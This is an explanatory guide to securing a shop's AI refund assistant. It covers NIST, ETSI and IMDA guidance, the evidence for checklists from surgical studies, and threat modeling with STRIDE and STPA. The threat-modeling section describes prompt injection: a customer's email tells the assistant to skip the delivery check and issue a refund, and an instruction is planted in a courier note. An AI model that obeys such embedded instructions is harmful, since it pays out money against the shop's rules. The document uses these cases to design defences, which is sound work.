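NIST has written mainly about processes. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide to managing risks to individuals, organisations and society, so it covers much more than security. NIST is now revising it. NIST also writes *profiles*, which adapt a framework to a particular technology or sector. A profile from July 2024 identifies risks specific to generative AI and proposes actions for managing them. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) outlines another for operators of critical infrastructure, but so far that profile is only a concept note.

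Another draft adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which already covers areas such as suppliers and monitoring, to AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* lists some of the additions. Companies would add models, agents, access keys and permissions to their inventories, prepare ways to contain an AI incident, and decide in advance when to disable an AI system's autonomy. The last item would suit the shop, which could decide, for example, that after three disputed refunds in an hour, every refund goes to an employee.

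NIST's draft is still under review, and its web page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name* explains that a White House order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

NIST published two documents on attacks and incidents in November 2026. The first, a draft catalogue of attacks and countermeasures, concentrates on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The second, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May. It covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks. The planned future work includes clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, the companies that deploy models, and users. So the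 shop has to write an incident plan while specialists are still working out how the AI company and its customers should divide responsibility.

### Advice from AI companies

Some advice from AI companies reaches other firms through these official documents. ETSI suggests Google's short guide to its Secure AI Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as further reading, but a company can conform without reading either. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework describes how OpenAI handles severe risks from its own most capable models, so it offers little to someone building a refund assistant.

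IMDA advises that test questions should resemble those the product will receive, drawing partly on Anthropic's work. It also recommends BIPIA, a Microsoft test set, for checking how a model handles instructions hidden in material it reads. BIPIA is directly useful to the shop, whose assistant reads emails from strangers.

Shazal and Koen's guide to shopping agents on Anthropic's models covers design in more detail. The shop could adapt the guide's payment button by letting the assistant prepare a refund and having an employee send it. The guide can be this specific because it deals with one kind of product. Shazal and Koen help businesses use Anthropic's models, so a team should look elsewhere for help deciding whether to use a model at all.

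### Which controls recur?

The table compares the main documents. A dash means a document has no heading or named item for the measure, though its details may touch on it.

| Measure | ETSI standard | IMDA kit | OWASP Top 10 | OWASP verification standard | NIST draft cyber profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of assets | Required | – | – | – | Included |
| Limited permissions | Required | – | Advised | Own chapter | Included |
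| Checks on suppliers | Required | – | Named risk | Own chapter | Included |
| Protection against attacks | Required | Detailed tests | Several named risks | Own chapter | Included |
| Logs or monitoring | Logs required, analysis recommended | Monitoring advised | – | Own chapter | Included |
| Incident plan | Required | – | – | – | Included |
| Human oversight | Mostly recommended | Affects how much to test | – | – | Conditions for disabling autonomy |
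| Measures against false answers | – | Detailed tests | Advised | Chapter on output control | – |
| Measures against unfair treatment | – | Detailed tests | – | – | – |

Limited permissions, supplier checks and monitoring each appear in four of the five documents, so a team with little time could reasonably start with them. But the documents draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently. ETSI cites OWASP's AI Exchange under ten of its 13 principles, and OWASP links its Top 10 to NIST's frameworks.

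### Harm without an attacker

The last two rows of the table matter a great deal to customers. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat when she has only 30. She waits too long and loses her money. This can happen without an attack, even if the shop has met every requirement in the European standard. The nearest provisions require operators to explain the system's limitations to users and recommend that operators check their logs for "desired outputs". Neither requires the shop to test whether the assistant's answers are true.

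Vulnerable users can be harmed in the same way. A customer writing about a late refund might mention that she is thinking of ending her life. Her message would count as ordinary in a security test, and the assistant might reply with a tracking number. IMDA treats emergencies as especially severe and advises a clear approach to handling them. The shop could transfer such conversations to a trained employee immediately, but it will build that transfer only if someone has anticipated the need.

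Unfair treatment is harder to notice, because each decision can look reasonable by itself. For example, the assistant might give goodwill refunds more readily to people who write fluent English, and no single customer could tell. In late 2024, IMDA and specialists from nine Asian countries tested language models for cultural bias and found it in everyday use as well as under deliberate provocation. A team that tests only with hostile prompts would miss the everyday cases.

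It is fair for the ETSI standard to leave these harms out, since it has "cyber security" in its title. The shop can fill much of the gap by adding Singapore's tests for accuracy and bias to the European requirements. Even then, there is little in either document about an ordinary failure in which the assistant confuses two customers with the same surname and refunds the wrong one. The European standard would limit the assistant's permissions, but the assistant needs permission to issue refunds. The Singapore kit would check what the assistant tells the customer, which could be polite and accurate. The shop would have to examine its own product to find this failure.

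## How do checklists work, and when do they fail?

Pilots and surgeons adopted checklists because people who know a job well still leave steps out. This is a more modest aim than anticipating unusual cases, and someone writing a general list is unlikely to think of a case such as two customers with the same surname.

An engineer releasing the assistant's fourth version late on a Friday can forget to check whether the payment service is in test mode or live mode, even though they know it has both. Most items on the World Health Organization's checklist for surgical teams are just as routine. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested 19 items, including confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics in the hour before the incision and counting the sponges afterwards.

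A checklist can also make people pause. Surgical teams go through theirs aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, because mistakes are much harder to correct after each of these points. The shop reaches a similar point just before it connects the assistant to live payments.

The pause helps junior staff, who may hesitate to contradict a surgeon but can speak more easily when the routine requires an answer. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced surgical checklists, and surgeons were more likely to listen. The completed list also records who confirmed what, which helps after an incident, although a ticked box doesn't prove that anyone did the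 check.

### Read first or confirm afterwards

With a *read–do* list, a person reads each item and then does it. This suits rare procedures that nobody should attempt from memory, such as a pilot's response to an engine fire. With a *do–confirm* list, people do the work as usual, then stop and check that nothing is missing. The surgical list is mostly do–confirm. Haugen, Sevdalis and Søfteland (2019), in *Impact of the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist on Patient Safety*, warn that read–do lists from aviation need careful tailoring before surgical teams use them.

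The shop needs one checklist of each kind. If the assistant starts refunding everyone on a Saturday, the person on duty should follow written steps in order, because they may never have switched off the refund tool before. For an ordinary release, the two engineers can build and test in whatever order suits them, then confirm the result against the release list. If they used that list as building instructions, they might build only what was on it.

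### What happened in surgery

Between October 2007 and September 2008, Haynes and colleagues followed surgical patients at eight hospitals in eight countries, including Canada, India and Tanzania. They recorded results for 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The researchers didn't assign the checklist at random, because staff in the same operating rooms would have carried the new habits over to the comparison patients. Some other change at the same time could therefore explain the improvement. The researchers argue that such a large improvement is unlikely to come from an existing trend, because the study took less than a year. The result also held when they left out any one hospital.

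Better memory explains only part of the improvement. The share of patients who received all six safety steps tracked in the study rose from 34% to 57%. At one hospital in a poorer country, staff gave antibiotics correctly to 30% of patients before the list and 96% after it, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. There, the list seems to have worked as a reminder. But at a hospital in a richer country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though staff carried out all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the list was introduced.

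Better teamwork might account for that, or the *Hawthorne effect*, in which people perform better because they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the result, but this doesn't rule out the effect, because teams without an observer filled in the study's data sheets themselves, so they also knew they were being studied.

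Urbach and colleagues (2014) then studied hospitals in Ontario and found no significant fall in deaths after the hospitals adopted checklists. The study was the largest of the 13 in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, with about 109,000 patients before adoption and 106,000 after. A study of that size would almost certainly have detected a halving of the death rate.

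In 2015, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues published a randomised trial from Norway, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They introduced the list to five surgical specialties at two hospitals, one specialty at a time in random order, and compared each specialty's results with and without it. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations without the list to 11.5% with it, and the average hospital stay fell from 7.8 days to 7.0. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

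The 11.5% complication rate excludes 820 operations in which staff used the checklist only partly or not at all, more than a quarter of those performed after its introduction. Including them raises the rate to 12.4%, a fairer figure because teams that skip a checklist may be the most hurried. The two rates imply that about 15% of the 820 operations had complications, still well below 19.9%. Either using part of the checklist was enough to help, or something besides the checklist was making surgery safer.

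The mix of operations had also changed, with orthopaedic surgery rising from 33% of the total to 55%. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticises the trial for this and for the excluded operations. After the Norwegian researchers adjusted for specialty, urgency, age and other illnesses, the odds of a complication were still almost twice as high without the checklist. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that complications fell, but it is largely inconclusive about deaths.

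The same review describes a trial in India that found nearly the opposite. Researchers randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Fewer patients died with the checklist, but the total complication rate did not change. The staff knew which group each patient was in, so they may have taken more care with both groups or with only one.

### Why the results differ

Supporters of checklists usually point to how hospitals introduce them. Each of the eight hospitals in the 2009 study had a local project leader, management support and a visit from the researchers. In Norway, the people introducing the list were present in the operating rooms at the start and gave staff feedback. But in their review, Haugen and colleagues describe British hospitals where the list "just appeared" in the operating room one day.

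They also distinguish compliance (staff completed the list) from fidelity (staff used it properly). A hospital can report perfect compliance while a nurse reads the items to people who aren't listening. Even compliance can be poor, especially when staff are in a hurry. An audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, found that staff had not filled in the list for 38% of emergency operations.

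This explanation is plausible, but it lets supporters credit the list when complications fall and blame the staff when nothing changes. To test it, researchers need to measure how well teams use a list and whether better use goes with better care. The Norwegian team did some of this in a later analysis of its trial. It found that the share of operations with timely antibiotics rose from 54.5% to 68.5%, and it linked actual use of the list's three parts to improvements of this sort.

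Hospitals also differ in how much they can improve. In the 2009 study, death rates fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the poorer hospitals and from 0.9% to 0.6% at the richer ones, though the second drop could be chance. Ontario's hospitals have more in common with the richer group, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. But this can't be the whole explanation, because complications fell clearly at the richer hospitals and in Norway.

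How much a release list helps the shop will depend on what the engineers already do. An item telling them to test refunds before every release adds little if they always do so, but it could prevent a costly mistake if they test refunds only when one of them remembers.

### A fairness checklist for AI teams

Madaio and colleagues wanted to know what people who build AI products would do with a checklist. They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies on a list for *fairness*, meaning whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others. They began with 14 interviews, then ran workshops in which participants used sticky notes to suggest changes to a draft and coloured dots to mark the easy and difficult items.

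Most of the participants' companies had no settled process for fairness. An engineer might happen to notice a problem and mention it to a colleague. People who raised problems often worried about their careers, and one participant described being "the annoying squeaky wheel". They hoped an official checklist would let them object without being seen as troublemakers and would protect time for fairness work, since busy teams first drop whatever isn't part of their official process.

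Some participants didn't know what to ask, and a list would give them somewhere to start. They wanted the items to come up when the team already paused, so the researchers arranged the list by stage of development instead of by ethical principle. Consulting the people a product might affect and monitoring fairness after release still looked hard to fit in. Several participants said their teams already monitored revenue or speed after release but not fairness, even when they had assessed fairness before release.

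Participants mainly feared that colleagues would complete the list and believe they had made the product fair. They had seen this happen with security checklists. They also distrusted numerical targets. One said that an item requiring a certain number of things "becomes easy to game, without making things more fair". Another pointed out that companies reward product managers for appearing to do the right thing.

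The researchers studied what practitioners expected from a checklist but left trials with working teams for later, so the study doesn't show how a checklist affects a product. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examines how practitioners adapt the fairness checklist to their own work, since general-purpose resources may not be specific enough to use.

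Prégent and Grinbaum's newer work didn't measure the effect of their ethics checklist either, so supporters of AI checklists still rely heavily on evidence from surgery. Surgical teams repeat similar operations thousands of times and largely agree on which steps matter, but people disagree about what fairness requires.

Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a better comparison. Structural engineers use some checklists to confirm that the right people have met and discussed the risks, including risks nobody could have listed in advance. However, little research has examined how well those checklists work. The shop's release involves both kinds of check. Checking which payment mode is on is like counting surgical sponges, while deciding whether the assistant gives goodwill refunds fairly requires a discussion.

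### Ticking without doing

Critics of checklists often complain that people tick items they haven't done. This happened in aviation, where misuse of checklists contributed to a series of airline crashes in the 1980s. Researchers found that pilots missed critical actions because they skipped or combined items they thought another check already covered. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures.

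Defenders reply that better design can prevent much of this. The aviation researchers recommended that the co-pilot read out each item and the pilot confirm it, and that airlines adapt the lists and keep them consistent with other checks. At the shop, one engineer could read out the release list while the other shows the relevant setting or test result on a screen, so that neither could tick an item from memory.

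A false tick can do more harm than a blank, because a manager who would have asked about the blank may see the tick and approve the release. This harm remains even if, as defenders of checklists can fairly argue, the person who ticked without checking would probably have skipped the step anyway.

Haugen and colleagues note in their review that a badly introduced checklist can also make teamwork worse. Some hospital staff with too little preparation became frustrated and stopped using the list, even though the hospital required it. The usual remedy is to explain the reason for each item and remove any item without one. This is easy for a firm of two engineers, because they can write their own list.

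### What the list leaves out

A checklist covers only what its writers thought of. IEC 31010 (2019), an international standard on techniques for assessing risk, notes that checklists make wide expertise available to non-experts, but that they work poorly in new situations with no relevant history and tend to encourage box-ticking where people should be exploring ideas. A refund assistant is new to the shop, but some of its parts, such as payments and access to customer records, have a long history of known mistakes. A checklist should help more with those parts than with the model's behaviour.

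Prégent and Grinbaum agree with critics that no fixed set of questions can replace ethical judgement, so they have groups debate the case while using their unfinished checklist. The World Health Organization also left room for additions by deliberately keeping its surgical checklist short and encouraging hospitals to modify it.

This is a good defence of checklists, but the critics' main point still holds, because users who have to add whatever is missing from the list need some other way to find it.

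A checklist can also become inadequate as the product changes, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the shop's first assistant only answered questions, and its release list included the item "the answers match the help pages". That item is still sensible after the engineers add the refund tool, but the assistant can now pass it and send money to the wrong person.

Checklists can be revised, and surgeons have adapted the original one to particular procedures, including complex robotic surgery. Somebody has to make the revisions, so the shop could name one engineer as the list's owner and require a review whenever the assistant gains a tool, a source of data or a new model.

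### Items too vague to fail

A checklist item is little use as a release condition if no result would fail it. If the item asks "Have you considered the risk of unfair outcomes?", a team that talked about it for two minutes can truthfully answer yes. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) criticise the European Commission expert group's assessment list for AI because most of its questions need only a yes or no and come with little advice on what to do next.

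The fairness checklist has vague items by design. Under one item, teams "scrutinize" their plans for possible harms to different groups, and under another they define their own criteria for fairness. Madaio and colleagues chose such wording to start discussions and to avoid targets that teams could game. Vague items make sense early in a project, when the team is still working out what could go wrong, but they are much less suitable on the day of release, when somebody has to decide whether the product is ready.

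For the shop's assistant, a typical vague item would be:

> The team has taken appropriate steps to prevent improper refunds.

The engineers could replace it with one that they can fail:

> An engineer who did not write the refund code signs in as a test customer on the version due for release, with the payment service in test mode. The engineer then calls the refund function directly in three separate requests, one for another customer's order, one for more than the customer paid, and one for an order that the shop has already refunded. The item fails if the payment service accepts any of these requests. The engineer records the results, the date and the version.

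The new item specifies a person, an action and a result that would stop the release. It also tests the refund function directly, without going through the model. This makes a short test much more informative, because ordinary code should refuse the same request every time, while a model may not.

A programmer could game this checklist item by writing code that blocks only these three requests. That is unlikely in a firm of two people who would bear the loss, but a larger company could guard against it by having the tester choose the orders and amounts without telling the programmer.

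The more serious weakness is that the item's first sentence covers only customers who have signed in. Customers can also email the support address, and the assistant must then work out whose order they mean. An engineer could mark the new item as passed every week while the assistant still confused customers with the same surname.

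## How is a threat model of an AI product made?

The shop's refund test leaves out customers who write by email. The shop's two engineers could reread their checklist many times without noticing the gap, but they would probably see it if they drew the path an email takes through the assistant. A threat model usually starts with this kind of drawing.

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains the wording of his four questions. A team first asks "What are we working on?" and then "What can go wrong?" Once it has some answers, it asks "What are we going to do about it?" and finally "Did we do a good job?"

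Shostack objects when people change "working on" to "building", because a team may then think it has to analyse the whole product every time instead of the part it is changing. For a first release, the two wordings cover the same work, since everything is new. In later releases, the narrower question saves time but can miss a problem caused by the new part and an existing one together. Suppose the engineers add a tool that changes delivery addresses. It looks harmless by itself, but combined with the refund tool, it lets a dishonest customer redirect a parcel to a friend, complain that it never reached her home, and collect a refund. A team working on one tool should therefore also check the parts of the product that tool interacts with.

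### What are we working on?

Security engineers often answer with a *data flow diagram*. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006), in *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, describe the version that Microsoft used. It has five kinds of element:

- a process, meaning a running program, such as the shop's harness;
- a data store, such as the order database;
- an interactor, meaning a person or service outside the system, such as a customer;
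- a data flow, which connects two of these;
- a trust boundary, which the engineers draw as a dotted line.

On the shop's diagram, the AI company's model is an interactor, even though it is the main part of the product, because it runs on computers that the shop doesn't control. Hernan and colleagues draw whatever is on the far side of a trust boundary as an interactor to remind engineers that it may not act as the designers intended, which is also true of a language model.

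In words, the diagram looks like this:

| Flow | What it carries | Does it cross a trust boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to harness | Chat message or email | Yes, anyone can write one |
| Checkout to order database | Name, address, note for the courier | Yes, customers type the text |
| Staff to help pages and system prompt | Edits | No, unless suppliers write some pages |
| Help pages and system prompt to harness | Instructions and passages | No |
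| Order database to harness | The order record | No |
| Harness to model | All of the above in one text | Yes, customers' data leaves the shop |
| Model to harness | An answer or a tool request | Yes, a stranger may have influenced it |
| Harness to payment service | A refund request | Yes, money leaves the shop |
| Payment service to harness | Confirmation or error | Yes |
| Harness to customer | The answer | Yes, it may contain someone's data |
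| Harness to log | Messages and tool requests | No |
| Log to staff | The same records | No |

An engineer drawing this diagram for the first time could easily forget the checkout. Hernan and colleagues advise checking that every data store has a writer and a reader, because all data comes from somewhere. Here, the order database is written to by the checkout page, where customers can leave a note for the courier. Anyone could put an instruction to the assistant in that note, and it would reach the model weeks later inside an order record that looks like the shop's own data.

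The courier's note also shows why the engineers shouldn't ignore flows marked "no". *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), which analyses a healthcare assistant, draws eight trust boundaries and assumes that flows inside each one are secure. Hernan and colleagues are more cautious and would spend most effort on exposed flows but still some on the others, since the person who drew the boundary may have made a mistake. Their approach is safer for the shop, because the order database sits inside its boundary and contains text written by strangers. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends treating the step that assembles the prompt as a security boundary, which would also catch the courier's note.

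### What can go wrong?

In 1999 two Microsoft employees proposed a memory aid for this question. Kohnfelder and Garg, in *The threats to our products*, wanted every product team at the company to use it during design. They called it STRIDE, after the initials of six kinds of threat:

- *Spoofing* is pretending to be someone else. A stranger forges the sender's address on an email and asks where a customer's parcel is.
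- *Tampering* is changing data without permission. Someone breaks into the help pages and extends the refund period to a year.
- *Repudiation* is denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. A customer insists that she never asked to cancel her order, and the shop has no record of the request.
- *Information disclosure* is giving information to someone who has no right to it. The assistant reads one customer's address out to another.
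- *Denial of service* is using up whatever the system needs to serve its real users. A prankster sends thousands of very long messages, so customers can't get through and the AI company's bill soars.
- *Elevation of privilege* is gaining a power that one is not authorised to have. A customer finds a way to call the refund function directly and sets the amount herself.

Engineers only need to ask about the threats that apply to each type of element in the diagram. In Hernan and colleagues' chart, all six threats apply to a process. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores, while spoofing and repudiation apply to interactors. The shop's diagram has 12 flows, 3 stores (counting the help pages and system prompt as one), 1 process and 5 interactors, so the engineers have 12 × 3 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 6 + 5 × 2 = 61 questions to answer.

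Most questions take a minute or two to answer, and some are valuable. For example, when the engineers ask how someone could spoof a customer, they realise that the sender's address on an email doesn't prove who sent it. A simple fix is to send order details only to the address stored with the order, so a forger doesn't receive them.

### An email that gives orders

Suppose a customer has received an £80 pair of boots and wants to keep them without paying. She tells the assistant that they never arrived, that a supervisor has already approved the refund, and that it should skip the delivery check. The model skips the check and requests the refund.

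STRIDE gives the engineers little help with this email, because they could answer every question about the email flow correctly and still miss the attack. The customer used her own name, so she spoofed nobody. Her message arrived as she wrote it, so nobody tampered with it on the way. The log is complete. The harness already had permission to issue refunds, so no part of the system gained a new privilege.

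Ordinary software would only store or display an email. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), current language models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. A model may therefore follow instructions that an attacker puts in an email. Developers can train a model to give trusted instructions more weight, which makes these attacks less likely to work but doesn't stop them all.

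Prompt injection fits under STRIDE's existing categories, as the method's defenders can point out, but they don't agree on which. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) files it under elevation of privilege. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) puts an email with hidden instructions under four categories, all except spoofing and repudiation. Hernan and colleagues warn against worrying too much about such labels, and they are right that a threat in the wrong category is still on the list. But the categories are supposed to help engineers think of threats, and an engineer who has never heard of prompt injection may go through all six without thinking of it, even though it could go under almost any of them.

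*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) documents this gap in a real product. The researchers applied three methods to a small company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The method that relied on STRIDE missed prompt injection. The other two, which come with lists of attacks on AI, found it in all four steps that use a language model. None of the three identified excessive agency, where a model has more power than its task needs. The study covered only one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which categories, so it is weak evidence of how often each method fails.

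The shop can close much of the gap with two extra questions. The engineers should ask, for every flow that ends up in the prompt, what would happen if the text contained an instruction and the model obeyed it. They should also ask, for the flow out of the model, what the worst request is that the harness would carry out. They need both questions because a defence at one point doesn't protect the other. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) splits tampering into two categories because a rule that cleans text on its way into the prompt has no effect on a command that the model has already produced.

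### When everyone is honest

Many failures need no attacker. The assistant can refund the wrong J. Patel even when both customers with that name are honest and nobody has tampered with the data.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the four-step method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which someone or something gave a command that was unsafe in the circumstances or failed to give a necessary one.

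The team first lists losses and hazards. One hazard for the shop is that a refund goes to someone who isn't entitled to it.

Next, the team draws who controls what. At the shop, the owner sets the refund policy. The staff control the assistant through its system prompt and can switch off the refund tool, and the assistant controls payments by requesting refunds. Information comes back as order records, payment confirmations and complaints. This drawing resembles the data flow diagram, but it makes the engineers think about what each controller knows when it gives a command.

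The third step is to take each command and look for *unsafe control actions*, which are the circumstances in which the command, or its absence, would lead to a hazard. STPA provides four kinds to look for:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| A controller doesn't give a command that safety requires | The assistant doesn't refund a customer who returned her coat in time |
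| A controller gives a command that creates a hazard | The assistant refunds an order that belongs to another customer |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant refunds a coat before the warehouse has received it |
| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | After a fault, staff suspend refunds but lift the suspension before anyone has fixed it |

The last kind applies only to commands that continue for a time, which is why the example is a suspension and not a refund.

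Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could come about. A controller acts on its picture of the situation, which may be wrong. Suppose a customer emails "My order hasn't come, please refund me" and signs it "J. Patel". The harness searches by surname, finds two customers and passes the first record to the model. That record is consistent with the email, so the model refunds the wrong person. A better model wouldn't help, so the engineers have to change the search to match customers on their email address and pass on no record if it finds none or several.

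The same step can uncover faults in the payment link. If the payment service sends the money but its confirmation gets lost, the harness may treat the refund as failed and try again. Giving each refund a unique reference and never paying the same reference twice would prevent this.

Carnegie Mellon University's safety lecture covers a lighter method called HAZOP, in which engineers apply guide words such as "more", "late" and "reverse" to what a component is supposed to do. For a component that should refund what the customer paid, "more" could mean refunding £320 instead of £32, and "reverse" could mean charging her again. HAZOP is quick, but it concentrates on faults in single components, and the Patel mistake arises between the search and the model. According to the lecture, none of these methods guarantees a complete list of hazards.

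### A plan for each failure

A written safety plan can cover attacks and accidents together. In *How to deploy AI safely* (2025), Yonatan Zunger, Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for AI, recommends one to any organisation about to use AI. He accepts that a safe release can still go wrong, but the team should understand as many possible failures as it can, have a plan for each, and be ready to respond to the ones it didn't foresee.

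The document opens with a short description of the system and the problem it is meant to solve. The team then lists the possible failures and what it will do about each. It may change the design, have another part of the system compensate for the failure, or make sure that staff will notice and can respond. Zunger counts the employees and the whole business process as part of the system. The work begins when someone has the idea for the product and continues until the product shuts down.

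Zunger's main example is an invented AI tool that helps a bank's loan officers. Any step that analyses information or makes a decision, whether a person or an AI does it, can go wrong in five ways:

- The data it receives is wrong.
- The data is right but means something different from what the analysis assumes.
- The analysis adds something that the data doesn't support.
- The analysis leaves out something important.
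- The analysis gives weight to the wrong things.

The second is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the loan tool is designed to take the average length of an applicant's periods of *continuous employment* over the past five years, but the bank's database supplies the average length of their *individual jobs*. A consultant who has worked without a break on ten six-month contracts has been continuously employed for 60 months, but the tool receives the number 6. It may then describe a reliable earner as someone who can't hold a job, and the loan officer has no obvious reason to doubt it. Neither a search for attackers nor a test of the model with correctly labelled data would reveal this error.

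The shop could make the same mistake with dates. Suppose customers have 30 days from delivery to return an item, but the date in the order record is the dispatch date. A coat leaves the warehouse on 1 June and arrives on 8 June. When the customer asks to return it on 5 July, 27 days after delivery, the assistant counts 34 days from dispatch and wrongly refuses.

Zunger also suggests imagining that a room full of keen but inexperienced new employees is doing the AI's job. A manager wouldn't let a new employee send out £500 because of one email, so the assistant shouldn't do so either. This exercise is useful for people with no security training. However, new employees make different mistakes and may notice each other's, while copies of the same model are likely to misread the same date in the same way. If the shop follows Zunger's advice to have a second reviewer check important decisions,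 it should prefer a person or ordinary code to another copy of the model.

### Which risk comes first?

By now the engineers may have listed thirty possible failures but have time to deal with only five. A common way to rank them is by expected monthly loss (monthly conversations × chance of the failure × cost of one failure). Here are three of the shop's risks, with invented figures, at 10,000 conversations a month.

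| Risk | Chance per conversation | Expected cases a month | Cost of one case | Expected cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's data leaks | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | £50,000 | £5,000 |
| Injected instructions produce a refund | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | £80 | £800 |
| The assistant gives wrong policy advice | 1 in 100 | 100 | £5 | £500 |

The leak ranks first by a wide margin, but its rank depends on a rate that the engineers had to guess. If the true rate is ten times lower, at 1 in a million, the leak costs £500 a month on average and ranks below injected refunds. The two risks swap ranks at about 1 in 625,000, and nobody at the shop can tell whether the assistant's true rate is higher or lower than that.

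A first year without a leak would be only weak evidence that the leak rate is 1 in a million conversations rather than 1 in 100,000. The assistant handles 120,000 conversations a year, so the shop would have a 30% chance of seeing no leaks that year at the higher rate and an 89% chance at the lower one. The engineers can estimate the rate of wrong advice much better, because if it is 1 in 100, they would expect to find about five cases by reading 500 conversations.

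The cost of a failure is also a guess, and an average can conceal the worst cases. Suppose that 99 leaks in 100 expose one customer and cost £50,000 each, while the hundredth exposes the entire order database and costs £5 million. The average leak costs £99,500, almost double what it would be without the worst case, which the engineers may never have considered. The average also hides the fact that the shop pays nothing in most months but could be closed by one very bad month.

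The ranking also depends on whose losses the engineers count. The £5 for wrong advice is what the shop spends on apologies and vouchers. A customer who misses the deadline to return a £60 coat loses £60. If every wrong answer cost a customer £60, the total would be £6,000 a month and wrong advice would move from last place to first.

Microsoft argues against ranking failures by likelihood multiplied by severity in very large systems. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a widely used product, yet people are tempted to dismiss it because its probability is low. Microsoft would prioritize failures by severity and use likelihood only to choose the kind of response. A rare but severe failure may need a person to step in, while a frequent one needs an automatic control.

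The point about scale is weaker than it looks, because a calculation that includes the number of conversations already allows for it. At the shop, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about once in eight years. But the warning about false comfort is sound, particularly for teams that use scores instead of money. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. The least likely failure with the worst possible impact and a constant but trivial annoyance both score 5, which counts as low risk. They acknowledge that the scores rely heavily on the judgement of whoever assigns them.

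A sensible compromise is for the shop to add a control for any failure that could ruin it or do a customer lasting harm, however unlikely that failure seems, and to use the calculation for the rest. The leak belongs in the first group whichever rate is right, so the engineers can act before they settle the argument about the rate.

### What are we going to do about it?

According to Shostack, a team can reduce any risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer. Removing a risk often means giving up a feature. If the shop takes away the refund tool, no email can trigger a refund, but customers wait longer for their money.

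To reduce a risk, it helps to divide the attack into stages. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) separates the conditions needed before an attack can begin, the attack itself, and the damage it does. For the boots, the customer must be able to get her text in front of the model, the model must follow the instructions in it, and the harness must issue the refund. The shop can't do much at the first stage, because it wants customers to write. At the second, it can mark emails as untrusted text. When Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz did this with a small model and also removed formatting from the emails, far fewer attacks succeeded, though some still did. The third stage is the most promising one to defend, because ordinary code can block a refund when the courier's record shows that the parcel arrived.

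The code will refuse some honest customers whose parcels went missing after delivery, so an employee has to handle those cases. Having an employee approve every refund would be simpler but expensive. If the assistant proposes 1,000 refunds a month and each takes two minutes to approve, at a staff cost of £15 an hour, the approvals cost £500 a month to prevent a loss of at most £800. Sending only disputed deliveries and refunds above £50 to an employee would prevent most of the same losses for much less. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) suggests deciding what a supervisor would need to see to check a new colleague's work. Here, that would be the order, the courier's record and the customer's own email. The assistant's summary isn't enough, because the email may have influenced the summary too.

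The engineers can now give each of the three risks a control, a test and an owner:

| Risk | Control | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | The harness fetches orders only for the account that is signed in. By email, it matches on the sender's address and replies only to the address stored with the order. | Create two test customers called Patel and ask about each one's order as the other. The test fails if any part of the wrong record enters the prompt. | The engineer in charge of the order database |
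| Injected refund | The refund code checks the courier's record and sends disputed deliveries and amounts above £50 to an employee. | Hide instructions in emails, courier notes and a copy of the help pages. The test fails if any refund goes out against the rules. | The engineer in charge of payments |
| Wrong policy advice | The assistant quotes the relevant passage of the policy and links to it. The shop honours its written answers. | Each week, compare 50 answers with the policy. The test fails if more than one is wrong. | The head of customer support |

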